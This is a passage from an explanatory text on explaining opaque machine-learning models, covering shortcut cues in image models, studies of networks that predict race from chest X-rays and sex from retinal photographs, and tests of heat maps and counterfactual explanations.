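People in her position therefore have a 97% chance of staying in their original cluster, and the tree puts the rest in a group they do not resemble. If the organisation uses the tree to assign people, the description is exact, but the organisation has to accept these mismatches. If it keeps the original clusters and offers the tree only as an explanation, the explanation is false for the people the tree would have moved.

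### When the questions are about pixels

A tree helps only if people understand its variables. "Is pixel 20,481 brighter than 130?" is easy to check with image software, but a patient learns nothing about her health from the answer, which might have been different if she had stood slightly to the left. "Is the 317th number in the representation above 0.4?" is worse, because only the model can compute that number. Gupta and colleagues note that standard ways of reducing the number of variables destroy explainability because they mix the original variables. A deep network mixes them far more thoroughly than those methods do.

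A tree also performs badly when each measurement carries only a little of the signal. In the invented clinic with 1,000 weak measurements, a tree for two clusters has only one question, so it can use only one measurement. It puts 52% of people in the right group. Adding up all the measurements and placing a cut-off halfway between the groups puts 94% in the right group.

This failure barely changes the price of explainability. A person's 1,000 differences from her own group's centre add up to about 798 on average, and those from the other group's centre add up to about 802. Putting her in the wrong group raises her share of the cost by only half a percent, so a tree can place people nearly at random and still have almost the same cost as the original clustering.

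### Groups that form around an accident

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's body language. In machine learning, a model shows a Clever Hans effect when it succeeds by relying on an accidental cue in the data and fails when the cue is absent. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported that every model it tested for spotting unusual cases showed the effect at least some of the time, and that combining several models reduced it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to models that learn general-purpose representations, which other developers then build on.

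The researchers combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which did. PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, turned each X-ray into a representation, which a classifier then used to detect COVID-19. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over sick and healthy patients, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image in the test correctly but raised a false alarm for 40% of the healthy patients from GitHub. The 40% figure comes from only 25 images, so the true rate could be quite different.

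To find the reason, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP. It takes two images that a model represents as similar and works backwards through the network to find the pairs of regions, one in each image, that contributed most to the similarity. For two X-rays of COVID-19 patients, these regions contained printed annotations. The model had correctly represented the X-rays as similar, but not because of anything in the lungs. BiLRP revealed this without using the diagnosis or the source of the images.

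Kauffmann and colleagues found similar problems with everyday photographs and factory images. CLIP, the general model behind PubMedCLIP, relied on a printed logo to match garbage trucks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn without captions, matched pictures of fish by the people in them. The factory tests covered PatchCore, an established defect detector, and D2Neighbors, the team's name for a simple detector that compares a product's picture with pictures of flawless products. Both relied partly on fine grain in the pictures. The table shows what happened when each cue stopped helping and, where the team tried a repair, how well the repaired model did under the same conditions. Truck and fish results are accuracies. Factory results are F1 scores, which combine the share of defects caught with the share of alarms that are correct; 1 is perfect.

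| Model and task | Original test | Cue no longer helps | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, fish | 82.2% | 78.6% | not tried |
| Barlow Twins, fish | 83.1% | 75.6% | not tried |
| D2Neighbors, factory defects | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, factory defects | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Kauffmann and colleagues inserted the logo into every truck picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the categories. For the factory images, they replaced the software that shrinks the pictures with software that also smooths them. This improved the pictures, yet the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. As repairs, they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text and blurred the factory images before the detectors received them.

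These changes are simulated, and the repairs worked because the team had already identified the cue. The team reported no repaired version of the COVID-19 classifier. It blames the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, for instance, learn to match two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both.

An annotation or a logo is easy to see once someone points it out, so a patient's lawyer could use it in an appeal. Fine grain is closer to an imperceptible pattern, since few people would notice if it were removed. Either kind of feature could produce a false group. If an analyst clustered X-rays by their PubMedCLIP representations, those with printed annotations might well form a group that looked like a newly discovered form of the disease.

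### Checking an unnamed feature against outcomes

One way to guard against this is to test whether a machine-made group or feature predicts something that wasn't used to make it. Waldstein, Seeböck and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning*, did this with three-dimensional scans of the retina. They trained a network, without giving it diagnoses, on 54,900 scans from 1,094 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The network learned to compress each column of a scan into 20 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the column. A further stage compressed the whole scan, about 67 million values, into 20 numbers.

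They then compared these features with measurements not given to the network. One feature, a17, correlated with the thickness of the retina (0.73), so the network had learned a sign that doctors already used. Another, a4, matched no marker known to retina specialists. Patients with more of it tended to see better, with a correlation of 0.30 for ordinary vision and 0.36 for vision in dim light. A map of a4 followed the large blood vessels beneath the retina, with holes in the middle in patients who saw poorly.

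Waldstein and colleagues tested 20 features against eight measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone should make about eight of the 160 correlations look significant. Chance is unlikely to explain a4's correlation of 0.30 with vision among 1,094 patients. But a4 accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in vision, and nobody knows what it is. It was less pronounced in patients with more of the known signs of disease, so it may partly measure the absence of those signs. It could also be an artefact of, for example, a cloudy lens, which might both dim the deeper part of the scan and blur the patient's sight.

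The 20 numbers for the whole scan are harder to interpret because nobody can draw a map of them. Together they explained 46% of the variation in dim-light vision, compared with 29% for conventional markers. This comparison appears in the paper's abstract, but the difference in prediction errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). For ordinary vision, the figures were 29% and 20%, and the difference in errors was significant but small, at 0.4 letters on an eye chart. On 100 patients from outside the trial, the numbers explained 21% of the variation.

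Two of the same researchers contributed to a later review, *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026). It covers methods that learn what healthy retinas look like and flag departures. It reports that they work best on signs with strong contrast and clear edges, such as pockets of fluid, and still perform poorly on subtle ones. So far they have mostly found what specialists can already see. The review still describes the 2020 discovery by its punched-out appearance rather than by an anatomical name.

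A correlation with outcomes can therefore justify further research on a feature that nobody can name. Using the feature to decide about a patient requires at least finding the same correlation at other hospitals and checking that the scanner or the selection of patients did not produce it.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Predictive multiplicity means that several equally accurate models give different answers for the same person. Two models that are each right 90% of the time may agree about everyone, or may disagree about as many as 20% of people if they are never wrong about the same person.

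The invented clinic shows how this can happen without any programming error. Suppose two teams each train a classifier on 200 people from each group, using the same method but different people. Each classifier is right about 87% of the time, but they disagree on about 17% of new patients because each learned slightly different weights from its own sample. For each of these patients, one classifier is right and the other is wrong, and their overall accuracy doesn't show which. Averaging the two scores raises accuracy to 90%, but many patients would still receive a different answer from another pair of teams.

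A developer can measure the rate in a real system, which depends on the data and the method, by training the model repeatedly and counting the people whose result changes. The factory experiment measured the rate for a related problem, in which the model stays the same and only the image preparation changes. When D2Neighbors' misses rose from 4% to 26%, at least 22 of every 100 defective products, averaged over five product types, must have received a different verdict. Models with similar test scores can also differ in how much this change affects them. PatchCore and three versions of D2Neighbors scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the original pictures, but between 0.74 and 0.85 after the change.

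To test whether clusters are stable, the analyst repeats the clustering on random subsets of the data, or from different starting points, and records how often each pair of people ends up together. If a person keeps changing groups, her placement depends on chance, and an organisation would struggle to justify a decision based on it. She can challenge the decision on this ground without understanding the features, but she needs access to the repeated runs.

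A stable result proves much less. Suppose 10,000 people have ages spread evenly between 20 and 80. K-means with two groups will split them very close to age 50 every time, so the test will show stable groups for everyone except people near 50. But the ages have no gap at 50, and someone aged 49 is closer in age to someone aged 51 than to someone aged 20 in their own group. X-rays grouped by their printed annotations could also pass the test.

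Repeating the analysis also does not test the analyst's choices. If she measures height in centimetres, k-means will put Ben with Dan however often she runs it. A more demanding test would vary the units, the variables and the number of groups as well, and report who stays together throughout. Ben would not stay with the same people in every run.

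## Studies of models that read race from X-rays and sex from retinas

Waldstein and colleagues found an unnamed retinal feature linked to eyesight. In two other medical cases, models predict a patient's recorded race or sex, and researchers are searching for what in the image makes this possible.

### Race in nine collections of images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) is the journal version of *Reading Race*. The study used nine image collections, including mammograms, chest CT scans and X-rays of hands and necks. The three largest contained about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta. The models' AUCs for recognising Asian, Black and White patients ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on patients whose images were not in the training data.

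A model can do well at the hospital where it was trained by relying on patterns specific to that hospital, so the team also tested each chest X-ray model on the other two collections. The AUCs were still between 0.91 and 0.98. The AUC of a chest CT model fell from 0.96 to 0.87 and 0.90 on outside data. The mammogram model, which the team tested only on Emory's own patients, had an AUC of 0.81.

The label in all these tests is the race that patients reported. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them in different ways, and Native American patients because there were too few. They treat race as a social, political and legal category, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. A high AUC therefore means that something in the images correlates with the recorded category. That could be anatomy, an illness that poverty makes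 more common, or differences between places in how technicians position patients and set the exposure.

The claim that radiologists cannot identify race from X-rays is less well tested. Gichoya and colleagues base it on a "widely held, but tacit, belief" in the profession, not on an experiment in which radiologists tried to do so.

### Explanations that fell short

Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations by giving simple models the suspected cue without the image.

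| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Average brightness of tissues | 0.50 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | above 0.95 |

The researchers also held some cues constant. The chest X-ray models still reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar BMI, and at least 0.91 among patients with no recorded disease. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team capped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up, and trained new models. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95, although the team could not confirm that the cap had removed all traces of bone. Models trained on images from a single hospital site or a single type of equipment could also still identify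 race.

These tests rule out each cue as a full explanation, but only as the team measured it. BMI, for example, is a crude summary of build. Two people with the same BMI can carry fat in different places, and an X-ray partly shows where. A model trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases across races reached only 0.75, which fits the team's account less well. Balancing a collection usually means discarding images, which could explain some of the drop, but diseases may contribute more than the list of diagnoses alone suggests. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of such cues could account for part of the result.

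An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues obtained an AUC of only 0.66 from the chest X-rays of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that its training method, which reused a model trained on other collections and adjusted only the last layers, lowered the score. They could not check this because they had no access to the data.

### Removing parts of the picture

The team next trained and tested models on filtered X-rays to find where in the image the signal lies. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. The models stayed accurate on low-pass images until the blurring was severe, and on high-pass images even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

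The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the team shrank the images to 160 by 160 pixels, and the models did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. For models trained on unaltered images, the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 when the team added noise to the test images, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 when it blurred them.

The team also divided each X-ray into nine squares. In the earlier version of the study, Banerjee and colleagues reported that deleting any one square left the AUC for telling White patients from others at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on one square alone gave 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row. A printed marker in one corner therefore cannot fully explain the result, because models did just as well without that corner. When the researchers covered the regions that heat maps marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at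 0.67 or higher.

Many weak signals spread over the whole image, like the thousand measurements in the invented clinic, would likely produce this pattern. The pattern does not prove that explanation, because a single cue that affects the whole image, such as the exposure or the image-processing software, could also remain after any one square is removed.

Gichoya and colleagues argue that developers may be unable to make models "colour-blind" by removing racial information from medical images, because the signal is so widely spread that no reasonable loss of resolution, detail or area removed it. They recommend checking models' results by race instead, and recording patients' self-reported race where possible to allow such checks.

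### Whether a disease model uses what it encodes

Banerjee and colleagues tried to find out whether models trained to detect disease also learn cues related to race, which studies of models trained to recognise race cannot directly show. They took a network that had learned to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The resulting model predicted race with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and to use them in their decisions.

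Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed why the second half of that conclusion does not follow. They repeated the test on the Stanford X-rays with four networks, two of which had not been trained on any medical images.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
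| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained only on everyday photographs cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet a new final layer could predict race from its representation as easily as from those of the disease models. This is possible because the new layer learns its own weights. If a network's representation records both the shape and the colour of an object, one final layer can sort by colour while ignoring shape, and another can sort by shape. Finding race in the representation is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race.

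Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease network actually used race to predict disease. They trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. It predicted disease about as accurately as a network trained on disease alone, which suggests that information about race did not help much. But its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the AUC obtained from the frozen disease network's features, so the disease network had not encoded race nearly as strongly as it could have. In the joint network's representation, the directions that separated races were also mostly different from those that separated sick from healthy patients.

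The team also examined errors, setting each model's cut-off so that 20% of all patients with a finding would be wrongly labelled "no finding". Among Black patients, the rate was 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston. The groups differed in age and in how common disease was, which could account for the apparent bias. When the team drew new test sets that balanced race, age and disease, the rate came close to 20% for every group.

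Even after balancing, the models missed pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, more often in Black patients. On the Stanford data, they were also worse at ranking Black patients who had it above those who did not. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race to detect disease, but they warn that their methods could miss weak links. The labels might also be wrong more often for one group because doctors had misdiagnosed its members, and rebalancing the test set cannot correct that.

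Later work more strongly supports the suspicion that models use a shortcut. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes a 2024 study by Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They trained models on X-rays from Boston to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The models that best predicted patients' demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups.

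This correlation is across whole models, so some other difference between them could affect both results. One repair method penalised a model for doing badly on its worst group, while another forced it to discard demographic information. Both narrowed the gaps, so a narrower gap does not prove that the original model had relied on race. On data from five other hospital collections, the repaired models remained accurate overall, but the gaps often did not stay narrow, and in some models they were large again. The models that had discarded demographic information did slightly better there.

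Discarding the information is not always fairer. Glocker and colleagues point to research suggesting that a model may sometimes need characteristics related to group membership to treat groups fairly, for example when the same sign means different things in different patients.

### Scanners, tubes and fat

Banerjee and colleagues thought scanner settings and technicians' habits could not explain the result alone, partly because two of the collections came from hospitals that imaged everyone in the same places with the same procedures. In 2024, William Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* that the settings used to take chest X-rays influence how models recognise race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis. Even hospitals with the same procedures for everyone can image patients differently in practice, for instance if sicker patients more often have their X-rays taken in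 bed.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, went further and attributed the models' success largely to such non-biological differences. They built a program that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. It proposes differences based on small samples, ranks them by how well they separate the full sets, then repeats the process, looking more closely at the relevant regions. On 57 pairs of sets with known differences, its first answer scored 47%.

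To study race, Shen and colleagues trained their own classifier on 15,000 X-rays, selected the White and Asian cases it classified with the most confidence, and compared the two sets. Several of the top differences concerned the position of breathing tubes and of implanted ports for giving drugs. Seven of the ten main descriptions of the Asian set stressed how normal the lungs looked, but none of those of the White set did. They connect this with Lotter's finding that some groups' images look less abnormal because of how hospitals take them.

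Their conclusion is broader than the evidence. The classifier was right about 75% of the time, so it may not use the same cues as the much more accurate models in the earlier study. The program also describes how two sets of images differ, which doesn't prove that the classifier relied on those differences. Testing that would require removing the tubes and ports from the images and checking whether accuracy fell. And because the program works in the vocabulary of radiology, it proposes things that radiologists can see and will miss any part of the signal that has no name.

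Research on heart scans comes closer to such a test. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR segmentation* (King, 2024) studied models that outline the heart in moving magnetic resonance images. Their accuracy can differ between Black and White people, depending on who is in the training data. A classifier recognised race well from the images but less well from the outlines alone, so most of the information about race was in how the scans looked rather than in the shape of the heart. Cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced the accuracy gap but did not close it.

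Lee (2025), one of the King's College London researchers, reports in the article *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans* that the classifier was up to 96% accurate. Heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and image flaws, such as movement blur, more than the heart. The Black participants had a higher BMI on average, which could mean more fat under the skin, but Lee says the team did not investigate this directly.

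The cropping experiment is useful because it changes the input and directly measures the effect on segmentation. It shows that something outside the heart contributed to the unequal results, though it doesn't identify what. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require a full explanation, which is to train models on cropped images. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tests this remedy, alone and combined with established methods of reducing bias, and checks the models on scans from a separate clinical collection.

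Almost every part of a chest X-ray carries some information about race, and a disease model needs the lungs, the heart and their surroundings, so no clear border separates what the model needs from what reveals race.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network on almost 1.8 million photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They wanted to predict the risk of heart disease, but the network could also identify a patient's sex (AUC 0.97), which ophthalmologists had not learned to do despite examining retinas since the 1800s.

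Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, repeated the result with a commercial service that lets users train networks without programming. They used 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, and reached an AUC of 0.93. The model correctly identified sex in 86.5% of held-out photographs from the same study and in 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

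Most of that drop came from diseased eyes. At Moorfields, the model was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision, but for only 69.4% of eyes with disease there. Korot and colleagues reasonably infer that the fovea matters to the prediction, but foveal disease can accompany changes elsewhere in the retina, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

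The team had set aside 714 photographs that specialists judged too poor to use because the main landmarks weren't clear enough, but the model still identified the person's sex correctly in 77% of them. In the one test image where a person's genetic sex differed from the sex on record, the model's answer matched the genetic sex. A single case proves nothing, but it illustrates that even a seemingly simple label can combine different things. The UK Biobank entry for sex came from a central register, and some participants had later changed it.

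### From a heat map to a testable cue

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) also reproduced the result, with an accuracy of 82.9%, in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. They then tried to find out how it was possible. Their colleagues suggested explanations ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara.

One idea was that the network detected a patchwork in women's retinas. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might create such a patchwork. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so cannot have it. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have classified their eyes as male. It classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female, so the team rejected the idea.

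The researchers next slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye, had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs. The centre of the retina mattered in about half. They marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these landmarks separated men from women poorly. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently, they noticed the angles between the blood vessels, which turned out to be related to sex.

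A Japanese team led by Takehiro Yamashita had reached a similar answer by starting with measurements that ophthalmologists already knew, such as vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the surrounding retina. The team combined these in a weighted sum, which predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 in just over 100 young adults. Women tended to have a more oval disc, a greener and bluer retina, and an upper artery closer to the fovea. Dieck and colleagues did not find the colour difference, but they had adjusted the contrast of their photographs in a way that may have removed it.

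The agreement on vessel angles carries some weight because the two teams used different methods. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, then followed 109 schoolchildren. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.56 at an average age of 8.5 years, 0.46 a year later, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. The value below 0.5 shows how much chance can affect results in a group this small, but the rise around the start of puberty fits the idea that sex hormones play a role. Even at 11.5 years, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and chance alone would produce two or three. Adding the measurements that did not differ significantly still improved the prediction.

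The formula from the invented clinic gives a rough idea of how much of each signal the known measurements explain. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.78 means that the group averages lie 1.09 standard deviations apart, while 0.97 means 2.66. The Japanese measurements thus achieve about 40% of the separation that Poplin's network did. For race in chest X-rays, the fraction is less than a quarter, since age, sex, disease and build together reached an AUC of 0.65 and the images more than 0.95. These fractions are approximate, and the retinal one compares different populations, but they indicate that most of both signals is still unidentified.

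Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, applied the method to 1,653 people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. Using 42 measurements, the method distinguished the sexes with an AUC of 0.80. The researchers concede that these measurements may not capture every difference between the sexes.

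Yamashita and colleagues also turned the prediction into a "fundus sex index" from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had somewhat higher scores than other women, but only 27 women had diabetes, and when the team considered all the factors together, only sex was significantly related to the index. The team nevertheless suggests studying whether men in professions such as nursing have more feminine retinas. The index measures how closely an eye resembles those of the men and women in one sample, and the study does not provide the evidence needed to treat it as a measure of a person's femininity.

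### Teaching people to see the difference

Once researchers can describe a cue in words, they can test whether people can use it. Dieck and colleagues created an online quiz that explained the visible signs, especially the angle between the vessels on the nasal side of the disc. Participants practised on 50 photographs with immediate feedback and then judged another 50 without it. About 200 people finished, including 30 ophthalmologists.

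The participants averaged 54%, which was significantly better than guessing but far below the network's 82.9%. The ophthalmologists did no better than the others. Combining all the participants' answers raised the score to 58%. The best individuals scored around 70%, but if 200 people guessed at random on 50 photographs each, the top score would typically be about 70% too.

Participants were taught mainly one cue, so the quiz results do not set a limit on what people can learn. The results do show that a true explanation can be of little practical help. Vessel angles differ between men and women, and participants knew to look for this, yet most still judged individual photographs little better than chance.

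Some researchers have tried to draw more cues from the networks. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) looked for specific, visible differences between male and female retinas, using only hypotheses suggested by a trained network and tools for interpreting it. Anyone who studies enough heat maps will see patterns, so each hypothesis needs to be tested on photographs that were not used to form it, with a measurement defined in advance.

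In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) report that earlier work of this kind found several markers that differ between healthy male and female eyes. They also cite tests in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling the sexes apart. These tests are firmer evidence that people cannot perceive the pattern than exists for race in X-rays, where the claim rests on professional opinion.

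Delavari and colleagues applied the approach to 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. They chose men and women of similar age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, so that the network could not use differences in these to tell the sexes apart. Their two models reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Results from several studies suggest that performance depends heavily on the amount of training data.

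| Study | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues, 2018 | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Delavari's earlier study, healthy eyes | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Delavari and colleagues, diabetic eyes | 2,071 | 0.75 |

Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetes may add further differences between the sexes, because their model, with fewer photographs, did slightly better than the earlier one. But the margins of error overlap almost completely, so the two models could easily be equally accurate. Heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The team hypothesises that diabetes might damage men's and women's eyes in different places. The maps show where the network found useful information, but not which feature it used there.

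### From a group to one patient

The researchers in both cases trained models for their experiments and did not examine products used in hospitals. According to Trafton, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices with AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology. The results give good reason to suspect that some of these products encode race or sex, since even an untrained network retains some of that information. To find out whether a particular product also uses it, the developer or an independent auditor would have to test the product on the patients it serves.

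The most convincing way to test whether the racial signal in a patient's image affected a single decision would be to change only that signal and run the model again. Kauffmann and colleagues could do something like this with truck pictures by inserting the logo. Nobody can do it with a chest X-ray, since Gichoya and colleagues found no region, texture or level of detail that contains only the signal. Cropping a heart scan removes everything outside the heart, including details unrelated to race.

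Error rates can still be compared. Suppose a model detects fluid around the lungs in 80 of 100 White patients who have it, but in only 75 of 100 Black patients who are equally ill. The hospital's records would reveal this gap. But of the 25 Black patients the model missed, it would probably have missed about 20 even if it had worked equally well for both groups. A woman among those 25 can prove that the model works less well for Black patients, but not that it would have found her illness if she had been White.

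## Tests of ways to show people what the model uses

The woman whose illness the model missed could not dispute her result until someone found out what the model used in her image and told her in a form she could check. Researchers have tried marking the important regions of an image, describing a similar case with a different result, and extracting concepts from inside the model. But in practice she may have only the reason the hospital or vendor chooses to give her.

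### Heat maps

A heat map shows which parts of an input most influenced a model's output. Some methods calculate how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others, such as Grad-CAM, use a coarse grid of numbers from a late layer of the network. Perturbation methods cover one region at a time and record the change in the score, as Dieck and colleagues did with their grey square.

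In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, and also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. A map that describes the model should change in both cases, but some methods' maps did not. The team compared these methods to edge detection, which outlines the shapes in any picture without a model or training data. Only two of the tested methods fully passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts a case in which a network trained on randomly labelled digits could only guess, yet many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for a picture of a zero.

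*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that later researchers argued that the test's results depend on the choice of pictures. Some methods that had failed the test passed it when these researchers used pictures that combined several objects or parts of objects.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested five popular heat-map methods on models trained to tell cats from dogs. One set of models was trained with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, a second with the watermark on half of each, and a third with no watermark. The first set learned to use the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals. But the heat maps highlighted the watermark whichever set the model came from. Whether a picture had the watermark explained more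 than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3%.

Heat maps did better in a test with a planted cue in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A model trained on pictures with a marker in one corner was right 98% of the time when the marker was there and 63% when it was not. On marked pictures, the strongest point of the map fell in that corner 96% of the time with a simple pixel method and 100% with Grad-CAM. It rarely fell there for a model trained without the marker. The two experiments used different methods and measures, and a watermark has many edges, which could themselves cause a map to highlight it. Heat maps can therefore locate a compact cue that a model relies on heavily, but a highlighted area does not prove that the model learned to use what is there.

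Evidence spread over a whole picture is harder to map than evidence in one area. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a program to detect AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews, where a customer can use a forged picture to get a refund. They wanted evidence that a platform could show a customer on appeal. They removed the regions that each map highlighted and checked whether the program's score fell further than when they removed random regions. On photographs with one edited area, 12 of 17 maps beat the random choice, but on fully generated photographs only eight did. No Grad-CAM map showed an advantage on either kind. With an earlier version of the program, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map beat the random choice.

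Results for medical images are also discouraging. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied models that give written answers to questions about chest X-rays. They covered small patches of each X-ray and recorded which ones changed the answer. They argue that a map highlighting parts of the image is faithful only if the model uses the image and the highlighted patches are the ones that change the answer when covered. None of the question-answering models they evaluated met both conditions.

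*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that the results of these tests depend on the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the model's answer or the correct one. It also cites findings that a change too small to see can alter a picture's heat map.

In the invented clinic with 1,000 weak measurements, a heat map could pass a removal test and still be useless. The clinic assigns a person to group B if her total is above the halfway point between the group averages. The average total in group B is 50 above that point, or 0.05 per measurement. A map of how much each measurement matters to the score would be one uniform shade, because all the measurements count equally. For a woman with the average group B total, the clinic could instead mark the values that raised her total most. Her 20 highest values would average about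 2.5 standard deviations above halfway, so resetting them to halfway would lower her total by about 50, to the halfway point between the groups. Resetting 20 random values would lower it by about 1.

The second map correctly describes her total. But those 20 values are high almost entirely by chance, and the 20 highest values of someone in group A would be nearly as high. The next patient's map would highlight a different set of 20.

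### The nearest case with a different result

A counterfactual explanation says what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change. For example, a bank might tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that she would have got the loan with £45,000. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed finding such cases by searching for the altered input x′ that minimises

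λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score she wanted. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises the distance d between the altered data and her own. The program raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to y′. To measure distance, they suggested dividing the size of each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results, because this tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. They argued that such explanations could help people understand, contest and change decisions without anyone having to examine how the model works internally.

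The same search can produce an adversarial example. If x is a photograph of a panda and y′ is a high score for "gibbon", the search may return a picture that still looks like a panda. In 2022, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argued that an adversarial example differs from a counterfactual explanation because it has to make the model wrong. It also doesn't have to be as close as possible to the original, as a counterfactual explanation does, and can lie somewhat further away if the model still gets it wrong.

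If a small change to a patient's X-ray changes the model's answer from "sick" to "healthy", the altered image might show what a healthy lung would look like, or it might show the same sick lung with a change that fools the model. The patient may be unable to tell which, because that requires knowing what the change means medically, and nobody knows that for an imperceptible feature.

Suppose the invented clinic tells an average member of group B what would have put her in group A. If the clinic measures distance by squaring each change and adding the squares, the nearest case has all 1,000 measurements 0.05 standard deviations lower. This is true but gives her nothing to act on. With the distance Wachter and colleagues suggested, every way of lowering the total by 50 counts as the same distance. The clinic could tell her to lower one measurement by 50 standard deviations, which is impossible,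 or to lower 50 measurements by one each, although any other 50 would do as well.

Her lawyer could make more use of it. An instrument that reads 0.05 too high on every measurement would wrongly put half of group A in group B, instead of 6%. The lawyer could therefore ask when the clinic last calibrated the instrument, without needing a medical theory of the pattern.

### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program learned

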